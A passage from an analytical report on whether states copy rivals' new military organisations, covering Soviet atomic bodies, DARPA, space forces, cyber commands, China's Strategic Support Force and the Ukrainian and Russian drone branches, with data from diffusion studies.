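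### The atomic weapons bodies

The United States built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, a secret organisation under an Army general, Leslie Groves, that controlled laboratories, factories and its own security. It bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. On 20 August the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), the country's highest wartime authority, issued a decree signed by Stalin that created two bodies. A Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police, would supervise all atomic work. A First Main Directorate under the committee would run the research institutes and factories.

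Their powers over people and money went far beyond those of any American combatant command:

- The committee set the directorate's funding, workforce and supplies, and the state planning agency had to include them in a special category of spending.
- Within ten days, the committee had to propose which scientific institutes and factories the directorate should take over from other agencies.
- No outside body could interfere with the directorate, or even ask about its work, without special permission.
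- Beria was to organise foreign intelligence on the uranium industry and on atomic bombs.

Fear is a plausible motive here, and the timing suggests a response to a visible shock. The Soviet Union already had a small atomic programme and had known about the American one for years from its spies. But Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR reacted to the atomic bombings of Japan* says that Soviet leaders had not understood how powerful the weapon was. After Hiroshima they ordered the work to speed up and demanded a bomb as powerful as the American one. The demonstration of the weapon changed their priorities, rather than the existence of the American organisation.

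The motive may also have been partly political. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* argues that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, thought atomic bombs relatively unimportant in a full-scale war. If so, they may have wanted the bomb as much for its effect on negotiations as for its use in battle.

The Soviet Union copied the American bomb much more closely than the organisation that built it. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The programme's administration followed Soviet wartime practice, in which small committees held almost unlimited authority. When the United States moved its programme to a civilian commission in 1947, the Soviet Union did not do the same. Both states had centralised at first, probably because a bomb needed physicists, uranium mines and huge industrial plants, all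 working in secret on one schedule. This similarity would have existed even if neither government had known how the other was organised.

The Soviet bodies produced an atomic bomb in four years. Many other states never founded similar bodies. West Germany and Japan, for example, had the industry to build a bomb but relied on American protection. They accepted that this made them dependent on an ally, and neither has suffered an attack that its own bomb might have prevented.

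### The Advanced Research Projects Agency and its counterparts

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States responded the next year by creating two organisations, the civilian space agency NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA. Neither copied a Soviet agency. Americans were reacting to the launch, and most of them knew little about the Soviet organisations responsible for it.

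The Soviet Union did not create a close equivalent to DARPA in its remaining three decades. In April 2012 Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister in charge of the defence industry, announced that "a Russian version of DARPA will soon be created" (The Moscow Times, 2012). The result, the Advanced Research Foundation, opened that autumn, 54 years after the American agency. Rogozin said it would take on "all high-risk and fundamental research projects" in the defence industry, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia to Take on 'High Risk' Defense Research Projects* (2012).

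Russia's military research foundation had a similar purpose to DARPA but far less money. Its 2014 budget was about $100 million, after a 12.5 per cent cut, compared with $2.8 billion for DARPA, according to The Moscow Times' *Military Research Foundation to Receive $100M in 2014* (2014). Alexander Golts, a Russian defence journalist, argued in The Moscow Times' *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed* (2013) that Russia had a more basic problem, because it lacked the community of experts needed to recognise a promising idea. A government cannot create such a community by decree, even if it can copy an agency's rules within a year.

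It is difficult to say how much harm the long wait did. The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing, where DARPA's money mattered a great deal. But it also had a planned economy, almost no private computer firms and limited access to Western components. Any of these, rather than the lack of an agency like DARPA, could explain the gap.

Lists of foreign "DARPAs" exaggerate how far the model spread. *Advanced research foundation in defense innovations system* names counterparts in Israel, India, France and China. France's DGA buys weapons for the whole French military, and India's DRDO, founded in the same year as DARPA, runs a large network of government laboratories. Both have much broader tasks than DARPA, which pays others to try risky ideas. Some American allies did copy the model deliberately, including Germany with SPRIND (2019) and Britain with its Advanced Research and Invention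 Agency (2023), but both of these agencies are civilian.

### Space forces

The three main military space powers have all reorganised repeatedly, in an order that simple copying would not produce. Martini and Silva trace the sequence in *Proposal for the Creation of a Brazilian Space Force*. The United States had a joint Space Command from 1985 to 2002. Russia founded the first separate space force in August 1992, dissolved it in 1997, restored it in 2001 and replaced it again in 2011. China put space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare into a Strategic Support Force in December 2015. The United States revived its Space Command in 2019 and added the Space Force that December. In April 2024 China split the Strategic Support Force into three parts, one of them an Aerospace Force.

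No country quickly copied the space force Russia created in 1992. It belonged to a poor and shrinking military, so it was neither frightening nor prestigious. China's destruction of one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007 was a visible demonstration and had more effect, though mostly on weapons. The United States shot down one of its own satellites the next year, the Cato Institute notes, but created the Space Force only twelve years after the Chinese test. By then, competition with Russia and China had increased support for a new institution, but there was also a domestic reason. An essay in Texas National Security Review's *Does America Need a Space Force* argues that the fighter pilots who run the Air Force always put aircraft first and treated space as a "stepchild". The essay still opposes creating a new service.

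Most of the countries that created military space organisations after the US Space Force was founded were friendly to the United States. Martini and Silva list fourteen such organisations founded between September 2020 and April 2024. The list includes Britain, Germany, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and China is the only American rival on it. China's Aerospace Force came out of the Strategic Support Force's space department, so its creation may have had more to do with problems inside the Strategic Support Force than with the United States.

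Bleddyn Bowen, a British expert on space warfare, told Aviation Week that the American decision had put military space "on the political map", which the article considers perhaps the main reason for the new commands. Bowen also suspected that, for the moment, governments were merely "rearranging the deck chairs" of their defence ministries. Allies had practical reasons too. *The Formation of the Australian Space Command* treats the Space Force as the natural comparison because Australia takes most of its cues from the United States. Europeans wanted both to work with the Americans and to depend on them less, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *European Militaries Join the U.S. in Space* (2021).

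Pakistan may have copied its rival India in setting up a military space organisation. India formed a Defence Space Agency in September 2018, and the agency started work the next April. Pakistan's air force probably set up a space command in September 2021. Fear is a natural explanation, given the long hostility between the two countries, but Pakistan acted when many other countries were also forming such organisations, and little is public about how it decided.

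Other countries have copied the US Space Force only loosely. The United States still has the only independent service devoted entirely to space, with a planned strength of 16,000. France and Spain added "space" to the names of their air forces. Japan began with a squadron of about 100 people, whose tasks included liaison with American, French and German space organisations, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Space Comparatively* (2021). Japan upgraded the squadron to a group in 2022, and South Korea also formed a squadron and then upgraded it to a group between 2022 and 2024. Most of these governments accepted the general idea that space needs its own organisation and then built what they could afford.

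It is too early to judge what the space forces have achieved, since they have not fought a war against each other. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that creating the US Space Force would have a one-time cost of $1 billion to $3 billion and add $840 million to $1.3 billion to annual costs. The seventeen years without an American Space Command had less effect than one might expect. Other commands took over its duties, and American forces kept using satellites throughout the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

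### Failed and uncopied bodies

These five cases are well known partly because other countries copied the organisations. This makes copying look more common than it is. Suppose rivals copy a share *p* of all new military bodies, and that historians later write about a share *r*<sub>c</sub> of the copied ones and a share *r*<sub>u</sub> of the uncopied ones. Among the bodies that people remember, the share with a copy is then

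$$\frac{p\,r_c}{p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_u}$$

Suppose rivals copy one body in five, and historians write about 90 per cent of the copied bodies but only 10 per cent of the others. Copied bodies would then make up 0.18 / 0.26, or 69 per cent, of the bodies in the histories. A reader would think that copying was the rule when it happened only a fifth of the time. These numbers are invented, but copied bodies will be overrepresented as long as they attract more attention.

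Several bodies on the margins of these cases failed or were forgotten. Few people outside the field remember Russia's space force of 1992 or the first US Space Command. Bahcall cites Joint Forces Command as a warning. If Churchill had not intervened, the RAF might have been a short wartime experiment, and historians might now cite it as proof that air power belongs to armies and navies.

Success creates a similar problem because observers study the winning side's organisation and tend to credit it with the victory. Roberts made this complaint about the Prussian staff. If Moltke had lost in 1870, observers might have treated the same arrangement, in which a chief of staff directed a war without commanding anyone, as an example to avoid.

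A better test would list every organisation of a given kind, including those that closed, and record whether rivals responded. The five cases here are famous ones, a selection that favours the claim that rivals copy out of fear. Even so, they show little quick copying by rivals, which counts against the claim.

### What the five cases support together

| Original | First major rival to follow | Delay | What prompted the rival | Allies and others |
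|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussian General Staff, famous by 1871 | France, 1890s | About 20 years | Defeat | Japan 1878, United States 1903, Britain after 1902 |
| Royal Air Force, 1918 | Germany, 1935 | 17 years | Rearmament after a treaty ban | Australia 1921, Italy 1923, France 1933, United States 1947 |
| Manhattan Project, public in August 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1945 | Two weeks | The bombing of Hiroshima | Many relied on American protection |
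| ARPA, 1958 | Russia, 2012 | 54 years | A minister's initiative | Civilian versions in Germany 2019 and Britain 2023 |
| US Space Force, 2019 | China, 2024 | 4 years | Probably internal reorganisation | More than ten, from 2020 |

Fear of a rival can produce a powerful central body very quickly, but the Soviet atomic programme is the only clear example. There the threat was unmistakable, the leaders knew roughly what they had to build, and a dictator could take people and factories from anyone. France after 1871 also feared a rival, but its leaders lacked that power and needed about twenty years to create such a body.

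More often, a state reorganised after its own failure and used a foreign organisation as a template or as an argument for the change. It took the scandal of 1898 to bring about Root's reforms and the Boer War to bring about the British army's, although both countries had known about the Prussian staff for decades. Sputnik and the raids on London also led to reorganisation, but without any foreign organisation to copy.

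When a country has only announced a new military body, mainly its allies have responded, and their responses have usually been small. Countries that waited rarely suffered traceable harm, because their existing services often did the same work under another name. France in 1870 is the exception, but it lacked a whole system of trained reserves and planning, which a new headquarters alone would not have supplied.

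AUTOWARCOM has only been announced so far. Judging by this record, American allies would be the first to imitate it, and rivals would react more strongly if its drones visibly won a campaign.

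## Cyber commands, the best-measured case of copying

Research on cyber forces largely avoids the bias towards famous cases, because two scholars have checked nearly every state, including those that never created one. Both found that cyber forces spread quickly. It is much less clear that fear of a rival's cyber force drove the spread.

### From seven cyber forces to sixty-one

Blessing recorded the cyber forces of all 172 United Nations members with active armed forces from 2000 to 2018. A cyber force had to consist of active-duty personnel and have the authority and ability to direct network operations, which include defending computers and spying on or attacking an opponent's. Seven states had such a force in 2000: the United States, Russia, China, Israel, North Korea, Greece and Thailand. Three more had one by 2007. By 2018 the total was 61, more than a third of the states in the dataset.

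A second count comes from Craig's (2020) Cardiff University dissertation, *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*. Craig searched 194 states for any military unit tasked with conducting network operations.

| Year | Cyber forces (172 states) | Military network units (194 states) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7 | 5 |
| 2005 | 8 | 14 |
| 2010 | 25 | 26 |
| 2015 | 48 | 48 |
| 2017 | – | 63 |
| 2018 | 61 | – |

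The totals are close from 2010 onwards but differ in the early years because the definitions differ. Craig includes units that Australia, Canada, India and Myanmar had founded by 2003, whereas Blessing's count for 2004 still includes only the original seven states.

If states had copied one design, most of the 61 forces would be in the same cell of Blessing's grid. In 2018 they were spread over all nine:

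| Model | Subordinated | Sub-unified | Unified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 16 | 12 | 5 | 33 |
| Service | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Joint | 1 | 6 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 23 | 21 | 17 | 61 |

The largest group, about a quarter of the forces, had given the task to an existing signals or intelligence body. Only ten forces had the same structure as US Cyber Command, and not all of them can have copied its rank, because six states already had a unified joint force in 2015, two years before the United States raised Cyber Command to that rank. Blessing concludes that the general idea of a cyber force spread without a dominant design.

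Some states did move towards the American model, though. The joint model grew from 2 of 25 forces in 2010 to 17 of 61 in 2018. Of the 15 switches between models, 11 were to the joint model and none were away from it. The states that switched to it may have been imitating the United States, or they may have found that a joint body suits a technology that every service uses, in which case they would have adopted it without an American example.

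Of the 54 states that founded a cyber force during the period, 39 started small by adding the task to an existing command. None of the 54 had abolished its force by 2018.

### Large militaries start sooner and finish later

Blessing also asked why some states quickly give their cyber force full rank while others reorganise it again and again. He attributes the difference to the size of the armed forces. A large military can spare people for an experiment, but it also has more services and agencies that want control of the result. A small military has fewer organisations competing for control and can concentrate on building the force.

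He tested this with survival models, which estimate the hazard, or the rate at which states take a step among those that have not yet taken it. The models cover 155 states and 89 steps, such as founding a force, changing its model or raising its rank. For the first step, the estimated effect of size is

$$\frac{h(kP)}{h(P)} = k^{0.892}$$

where *P* is the number of active-duty personnel, *h* is the hazard and *k* is how many times larger one military is than another. If it is 10 per cent larger, its hazard is about 9 per cent higher. (The dissertation gives the increase as 1.088 per cent, but 1.088 is the ratio of the two hazards.) If it is twice as large, its hazard is about 86 per cent higher.

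Blessing then simulated two militaries that differed only in size, one with 750,000 soldiers and the other with 40,000. Both belonged to high-spending democracies with good technical expertise. After ten years, the larger military had roughly a 50 per cent chance of having founded a cyber force, and the smaller one about 5 per cent. After fifteen years, the chances were over 95 per cent and under 30 per cent. But from about thirteen years after the first cyber force, the smaller military was more likely to have reached the unified level.

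The United States and Estonia illustrate the difference. The Pentagon took almost nineteen years to move from its first cyber force to a unified command. It founded the force under a support agency in late 1998, moved it to a combatant command in 2001, and made it a sub-unified command in 2010 and a unified command in 2017. Estonia gave the task to an existing communications unit in 2009, then founded a unified Cyber Command in a single step in 2018.

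The finding about which states start first is much better supported than the finding about which states reach the unified level. Only seven states changed their model in a way the analysis counts as a separate stage, and only 17 reached the unified level. The regression found no significant effect of size on reaching that level, so the claim about small militaries rests mainly on the simulation.

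The same models include a measure of copying, the distance between a state's cyber force and the worldwide mix:

$$d_i = \sqrt{(b_i-B)^2+(s_i-S)^2+(j_i-J)^2}$$

Here *b*, *s* and *j* are the state's scores for the branch, service and joint models, and the capital letters are the average scores for all states with a cyber force. The scores rise with the force's rank. Blessing finds that states far from the average moved faster at first but more slowly later, and takes this as a sign of growing pressure to conform. The measure cannot show why states founded a force. A state without one scores zero on all three models, so in any given month all such states are the same distance from the average. The effect on foundings could therefore come from anything that changed over time, such as the growth of the internet.

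### Rivals or allies

Kostyuk (2024), in *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity*, argues that alliances explain the spread better than threats, which cannot explain it alone. An ally with a capable cyber force has a reason to help a partner without one, because an intruder can use the partner's weak network to harm the whole alliance. The partner accepts because help is cheaper than starting alone. It may also fear that the ally will abandon it in a conventional war if it contributes nothing. Her data on when states began to develop military cyber capacity between 2000 and 2018 support this argument.

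American practice fits this account. FDD's *Building Partner Capabilities for Cyber Operations* (2023) reports that the US military had carried out dozens of overseas missions in a few years to strengthen allied infrastructure and learn lessons for defence at home. Fear of abandonment can also lead a state to build cyber capacity without allied help. Kirisci and Haskologlu's *How Does Military Professionalization Affect Cyber Capacity Development* attributes Estonia's build-up partly to worry that the major NATO allies might not support it enough in an attack. More recently, EU Cyber Direct's *The Risk of Making Offensive Cyber the New Shiny Silver Bullet* gives uncertainty about the United States as one reason for Europe's growing interest in offensive cyber operations.

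Craig finds that states with more rivals and more programming skill were more likely to have a military network unit. An average state had about a 12 per cent chance of having one, while an otherwise average state with one standard deviation more rivals had a 28 per cent chance. Programming skill, which Craig measured by results in international mathematics and computing competitions for school students, had a larger effect, raising the chance from 12 to 33 per cent. National wealth and the size of the software industry made no clear difference once he accounted for skill.

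The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Kostyuk's data record when a state gave its defence ministry a new cybersecurity responsibility, according to Kirisci and Haskologlu, who reuse the data. Craig records whether a state had a military unit in each year, so a unit founded in 1998 counts again every year until 2017. A ministry can take on a responsibility years before it has a unit. Allies may matter most when a state decides to begin, while a supply of skilled programmers may matter most when it builds the unit.

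They also mean different things by "threat". The rivals in Craig's main result are ordinary international rivals, whose disputes may have nothing to do with computers. His measures of cyber threats were much weaker predictors. A state whose rivals had cyber units was no more likely to have one itself, and past cyber attacks were significant in only two of his four models. He concludes that states did not follow the action-reaction pattern of a classic arms race. His view of cyber threats is therefore close to Kostyuk's.

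Craig's models do not include alliances. Since states with many rivals have more reason to seek allies, some of the apparent effect of rivalry could be an effect of alliances. His forecast of the next five states to found a unit is consistent with this. It named Serbia, Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Croatia and Ireland. All but Serbia and Ireland belong to NATO, including the two where Craig found plans for a new military cyber body, the Czech Republic and Croatia. A model that included both rivals and allies, and tested their effects on both outcomes, would help settle the question.

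A cyber attack makes a state more likely to found a cyber unit, but does not explain most foundings. Craig's *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities* examined 95 countries that had suffered publicly known attacks at some point. These countries founded units in 9.8 per cent of the years when they had been attacked in the previous three years, and in 3.1 per cent of other years. But those other years were much more common, so 32 of the 51 foundings took place in them.

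National cybersecurity strategies have spread more widely than military cyber units. Craig counted 131 states with a strategy by 2017, about twice as many as had a unit. Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024), in *Role of International Organizations and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion*, link the spread of strategies to membership of international organisations and alliances. *Developing Digital Capacity*, a study of more than 100 states, finds that outside experts and partners' policies encourage adoption. Outside advice probably has more influence on strategies than on units because a government can write a strategy without having enough programmers to carry it out.

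### US Cyber Command and the wave of foundings

Military cyber forces existed more than a decade before US Cyber Command opened in 2010, although its visibility makes it the obvious candidate for having started the wave. *What Is a Cyber Warrior* (2021) traces American military work on computer security from 1967 and describes how slowly the armed forces came to see routine tasks such as patching software as warfare. The United States created its first cyber force in 1998, after an exercise exposed weaknesses in Pentagon networks and after a series of real intrusions. According to Craig, China and North Korea also had units by then.

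The two counts differ on when the wave began. In Blessing's data, 15 states founded a force between 2007 and 2010, or five a year, and the pace then fell slightly to 4.5 a year from 2010 to 2018. The spread was therefore already rapid around the time Cyber Command opened. Craig's count rose by fewer than two a year until 2009 and by more than five a year afterwards, which fits the idea of an American trigger better.

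But in 2010 researchers also discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Craig suggests that this attack, which showed that code could destroy machinery, may have prompted the increase. Large cyber attacks had also hit Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. Each of these events gave governments a reason to found a cyber force, whether or not the United States had one.

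Iran's case shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Iran founded its Cyber Defence Command in 2010 with the same structure as US Cyber Command, a sub-unified joint body. It appeared to have copied a hostile rival's design within months, but it had also just been the target of Stuxnet, which gave it an urgent reason of its own to create a command. South Korea, an American ally, founded a cyber command the same year but chose a different structure.

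Aaron Brantly, an American political scientist, has argued that the founding of Cyber Command sped up a security dilemma. This cannot explain why Russia, China and North Korea founded cyber forces, because all three already had them by 2000. Craig also did not find that American rivals were more likely than other states to have a cyber unit once he accounted for skill, other rivalries and the passing of time. Brantly could still be right about existing forces, because a count of organisations would not show whether the new command led Russia, for example, to hire more hackers or prepare more attacks.

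Another explanation is that the United States spread an idea by calling cyberspace a "domain" like land, sea, air and space. *What's in a Name?* (2021), by the political scientist Jordan Branch, studies how the American military came to use this term. It is a metaphor, because a network consists of machines and software that people own and can redesign. Calling cyberspace a domain makes it seem natural for the military to fight there and to have a headquarters for the purpose. Branch argues that officials used this language to support the creation of Cyber Command. The Senate committee's staff later used the same reasoning in reverse to argue against a separate drone service.

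Other governments could adopt the word without adopting the American design, which would produce the mixture of structures in Blessing's data. NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations in July 2016, and the next year Craig's count rose by nine, its largest annual increase. The timing is only suggestive, because his count also includes states outside NATO and many governments must have planned their units earlier.

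Cyber Command therefore probably strengthened an existing trend. It gave allies a counterpart to work with and officers elsewhere an example to cite. The evidence that it led rivals to create cyber forces is weak.

### What adopters obtained

Many governments obtained a command without much ability to use it. In *No Shortcuts* (2022), the political scientist Max Smeets explains why building a military cyber force is difficult. It requires skilled people, knowledge of flaws in an opponent's software, tools to exploit them, computers for testing and launching operations, and an organisation to coordinate all of these. Founding a headquarters mainly provides the organisation. Smeets considers people the most important requirement, which fits Craig's finding that programming skill predicts which countries have a cyber unit.

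Unlike a tank, a cyber weapon may also stop working as soon as the opponent discovers it and repairs the flaw it exploits. Blessing adds that others can then modify the weapon and use it against the state that built it. A state that buys tools for its new command but neglects research will soon have few that work. An ally can therefore help more by training people over several years than by handing over a finished product.

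NATO shows the resulting gap between organisation and ability. By 2022 more than half of its members had or were acquiring the means for offensive operations, according to *Five good reasons for NATO's pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations* (2022). HCSS's *NATO Allies' Offensive Cyber Policy* reports that most members have a cyber command or are setting one up, but that their capabilities differ vastly. CEPA, a Washington think tank, sums this up as "many defend, but few fight". Even the Netherlands, which has had a unified command since 2018, mostly responds to foreign interference by sharing intelligence and coordinating with others.

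CEPA wants NATO to attack more often, so it treats this restraint as a failure. However, a government may have capable operators but decide not to use them, because an operation would reveal its access to an opponent's network or risk retaliation. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a government lacks capable operators or has chosen not to use them.

The Philippines, an American ally, had assigned cyber operations to its army's signals corps by 2016. *In Technology We Trust* (2025) attributes the military's difficulties in building a cyber force to three domestic causes: officers have a limited understanding of what cyber operations can achieve, government agencies disagree over who is responsible, and the armed forces give priority to internal security. Instructors from an ally cannot settle the dispute between agencies.

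Cyber forces do not seem to have made their owners safer either. Craig examined attacks between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that cyber capabilities were associated with more attacks. States with stronger defences, as measured by secure internet servers, national incident response teams and national strategies, also suffered more attacks. He attributes this to the number of ways into a modern network, since a determined attacker needs only one that the defender has missed.

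The correlation does not show that cyber forces cause attacks. States that have been attacked build defences, and advanced economies have both more defences and more targets worth attacking. An incident response team may also discover attacks that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Still, if cyber commands strongly deterred attacks, states that had them should have suffered noticeably fewer than similar states without them, and Craig found no sign of this.

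### China's Strategic Support Force and its successors

China is the strongest military rival of the United States, and for a time it centralised more than the United States did. Before 2016, two departments of the Chinese general staff shared most of the cyber work. The Third Department intercepted communications and spied on foreign networks, while the Fourth Department handled electronic warfare and network attack.

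On 31 December 2015 China founded the Strategic Support Force, as part of a wide reform of the armed forces under Xi Jinping. The new force took over these tasks along with military satellites, launch sites and psychological warfare. It had one department for space and another for networks. *China's Strategic Support Force* (2018), by John Costello and Joe McReynolds, describes how China built it mainly by moving existing units under a new headquarters. This let the force start quickly, but the units kept their old habits.

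Some of the design resembled American practice. US Strategic Command oversaw both space and cyber operations at the time, and China put the same two fields under one commander. The wider reform also separated the bodies that prepare forces from the regional commands that direct them in war, much as the United States had done. Chinese officers had studied American campaigns closely since the 1991 Gulf War, which convinced them that satellites and computer networks would decide future wars.

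But China did not copy Cyber Command when it built the Strategic Support Force. Cyber Command borrows its people from the services, whereas the Strategic Support Force had its own. Blessing classes the Chinese force as a unified service, a structure that only Germany shared in 2018. It also combined spying and attack, while in the United States the National Security Agency and Cyber Command have shared a leader but remained separate. Chinese officers had called for combining network attack with electronic warfare since around 2000, a decade before Cyber Command opened. China seems to have taken the general lesson from American wars and built an organisation from its own ideas and existing units.

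China dissolved the Strategic Support Force on 19 April 2024, after a little more than eight years. Three bodies replaced it:

- The Aerospace Force took over satellites and other space operations.
- The Cyberspace Force took over network operations, including attack and espionage.
- The Information Support Force builds and protects the networks that connect the rest of the armed forces.

All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi that commands the armed forces, and rank below the army, navy, air force and rocket force.

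China has not fully explained the decision. McReynolds and Costello argued in *Planned Obsolescence* (2024) that the Strategic Support Force had probably been transitional. On this view, China needed a strong headquarters to take units away from the old departments, but not after the units had settled into their new roles. A less flattering explanation is that the space and network departments had little to do with each other, so the headquarters above them mostly added delay. Corruption investigations in the armed forces in 2023 may also have made Xi want closer control. These explanations are compatible, and public evidence does not show which mattered most.

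The reform removed a layer of command but did not return cyber operations to the services. The Cyberspace Force is still a central body and now reports more directly to the top leadership. China gave up combining several technologies under one commander but kept specialised commands. Its experience is therefore a warning for proposals as broad as the Digital Command, and is less relevant to AUTOWARCOM, whose planned mission is narrower.

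The change also brought China closer to the American arrangement. The United States had separated cyber from Strategic Command in 2017 and space in 2019, and China separated its space and cyber forces in 2024. Chinese planners certainly knew of the American changes, but they could have found the same faults in their own headquarters.

The founding of the Strategic Support Force in 2015 and its dissolution in 2024 were also poor guides to Chinese capability. Many of the same people did the same work before, during and after the force's existence, and much of what changed was whom their units reported to. An observer who judged capability by the headquarters would have seen a large advance and then a retreat.

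The Strategic Support Force shows that a state can close a central technical command. Xi could order the closure without asking a legislature or bargaining with the services. Blessing's data, which end in 2018, contain no case of a state restructuring a unified cyber force.

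## Drone forces and military AI offices since 2018

Researchers can count new cyber forces but can rarely show why their founders created them. Drone forces are still few, and several of their founders publicly explained their reasons on known dates, so researchers can more easily check who cited whom. Military AI offices have spread more widely since 2018, but there is less evidence of this kind about them.

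### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the decree for a Ukrainian drone branch on 6 February 2024, almost two years into Russia's full-scale invasion. In his address that evening (President of Ukraine, *I signed a decree initiating the establishment of a separate branch*, 2024), he based the case for it on Ukraine's experience in the war. He said drones had changed the situation in the Black Sea and were largely responsible for repelling ground assaults. He also said the armed forces needed special posts, units and training for drone crews, and that the new branch would improve coordination, planning and supply. He mentioned no foreign model, which fits independent invention. Janes (2024) dates the official founding to 11 June 2024 and calls the branch the world's first unmanned force.

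At first the branch mainly supported existing drone units. *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* (Stepanenko, 2024) lists the branch's tasks as supplying drones, training specialists, planning operations and working with manufacturers. The branch's first commander, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, promised not to take drone units away from the army's brigades because he thought doing so would be "destructive".

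The branch took on a larger combat role under Robert Brovdi, who replaced Sukharevskyi in June 2025. His first order combined 12 units into a single grouping, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *USF units destroy over 100,000 Russian servicemen in year* (2026). He also relies heavily on a reward system in which successful units earn points to exchange for more drones and other equipment.

Ukrainians still disagree about who should command the country's drone units. Some want to put them under the corps commanders responsible for each part of the front. In December 2026 the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said he supported in principle unified command within an area but advised against an abrupt change. He said the drone force and the other units had already resolved their misunderstandings. American critics of a separate drone command raise the same question.

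Drapatyi was also setting up a separate Long-Range Effects Command to plan and carry out strikes deep inside Russia. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Long-Range Effects Command to Systematize Deep Strikes Into Russia* (2026) reports that the command will replace a temporary joint centre and the drone branch will keep all its units. Ukraine, the state with the most experience of a drone force, has therefore not given that force every mission that drones perform, and has organised the new command around a task rather than a type of machine.

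### The Ukrainian force's results

Brovdi publishes detailed figures, which he says his staff have verified in Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield data system. The table compares the grouping's first year, its plan for the second year and autumn 2026. The autumn figures come from UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026).

| Period | Russian soldiers killed or wounded | Per day | Targets hit | Per day |
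|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 to 4 June 2026 | 100,082 | 280 | 350,000 | 980 |
| Plan for the following year | 200,000 | 550 | 650,000 | 1,780 |
| September to November 2026 | 50,289 | 550 | 188,145 | 2,070 |

The force roughly doubled its daily results and was on course to meet its plan. For the three months of autumn, it reported an average cost of $1,050 per Russian soldier killed or wounded, and it lost 82 of its own people. These are the force's own numbers, and crews who earn equipment by hitting targets have an incentive to record as many hits as they can.

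The force is also small. Brovdi said in June 2026 that it made up 2.5 per cent of Ukraine's armed forces and caused about a third of Russian losses, according to RBC-Ukraine. If *s* is its share of the losses inflicted and *p* its share of personnel, the losses per member, compared with the rest of the armed forces, are

$$\frac{s/(1-s)}{p/(1-p)} = \frac{0.333/0.667}{0.025/0.975} \approx 19.5$$

The average member of the drone force accounts for nearly twenty times as many Russian losses as the average member of the other forces. But the figure for the other forces includes cooks, mechanics and medics, and the comparison does not separate the effect of drones from the effect of putting them under a central force. Testing whether centralisation helps would require comparing crews inside the force with equally well-equipped crews in ordinary brigades, or comparing the same crews before and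 after they joined.

UNIAN cites a Ukrainian defence ministry figure of more than 257,000 verified drone strikes by all Ukrainian forces in October 2026, the highest monthly total to that point. At that rate, they would have made about 771,000 strikes over the three months of autumn. If the ministry's count and the central force's count use the same definition, the central force made roughly a quarter of those strikes, so Ukraine's success with drones is mostly the work of crews outside its drone branch.

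### Russia's drone branch

Russia is the clearest case of a rival responding. On 28 November 2024 a journalist asked Vladimir Putin whether Russia should create a drone branch as Ukraine had done, and he replied that the defence ministry was considering it. On 16 December the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced plans for a branch with the same name as Ukraine's, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Long War Journal's *Russia announces plans to form Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024) describes the plan as following Ukraine's move.

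In June 2025, Putin confirmed that Russia was creating unmanned systems forces. He said "We know how the enemy operates" but denied that Russia was lagging behind (Kizilov, *Putin announces creation of unmanned systems forces in Russia*, 2025). On 12 November, the branch's deputy commander, Sergei Ishtuganov, said that its first regiments and battalions existed and that training had begun (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces*, 2025). This was 17 months after Ukraine officially founded its own branch. Of the historical rivals considered earlier, only the Soviet Union moved faster, after Hiroshima.

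Ukrainian commanders are certain that Russia copied them. Brovdi says it took over the "existing franchise" of his force, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026). Remarks on the Russian side are better evidence, because a commander benefits when people regard his force as the original. When Russia replaced the reported first head of its drone branch in August 2026, one pro-war channel called it the end of a shameful story about a "Russian analogue of Madyar", using Brovdi's call sign (The Insider's *Войска беспилотных систем России вместо Юры Унитаза возглавил генерал Денис Лямин* (2026)).

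Russia also had its own reasons to centralise. Stepanenko, writing for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, agrees that Russia was probably trying to catch up with Ukraine. But she thinks the ministry mainly wanted control over drone units that soldiers and volunteers had formed without permission. Private donors paid for many of the drones, and the crews were often officially assigned to other jobs. Russian sources complained of companies with 20 assault infantrymen and 70 informal drone operators, signallers and evacuation specialists. By registering the real specialists, the ministry could send the rest to the infantry. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) also considers central control a very likely aim.

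The ministry had begun this work in August 2024, when it founded the Rubikon centre, which forms drone detachments, trains instructors and tests equipment. Ukraine's branch had opened two months earlier, so Rubikon may have been a response to it. But Russia would probably have had to bring its informal units under control eventually, even without Ukraine's example. Fear of a rival and domestic interest both fit the Russian case, and the Ukrainian branch probably influenced the new organisation's form and rank more than the decision to centralise.

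#### Structure and size

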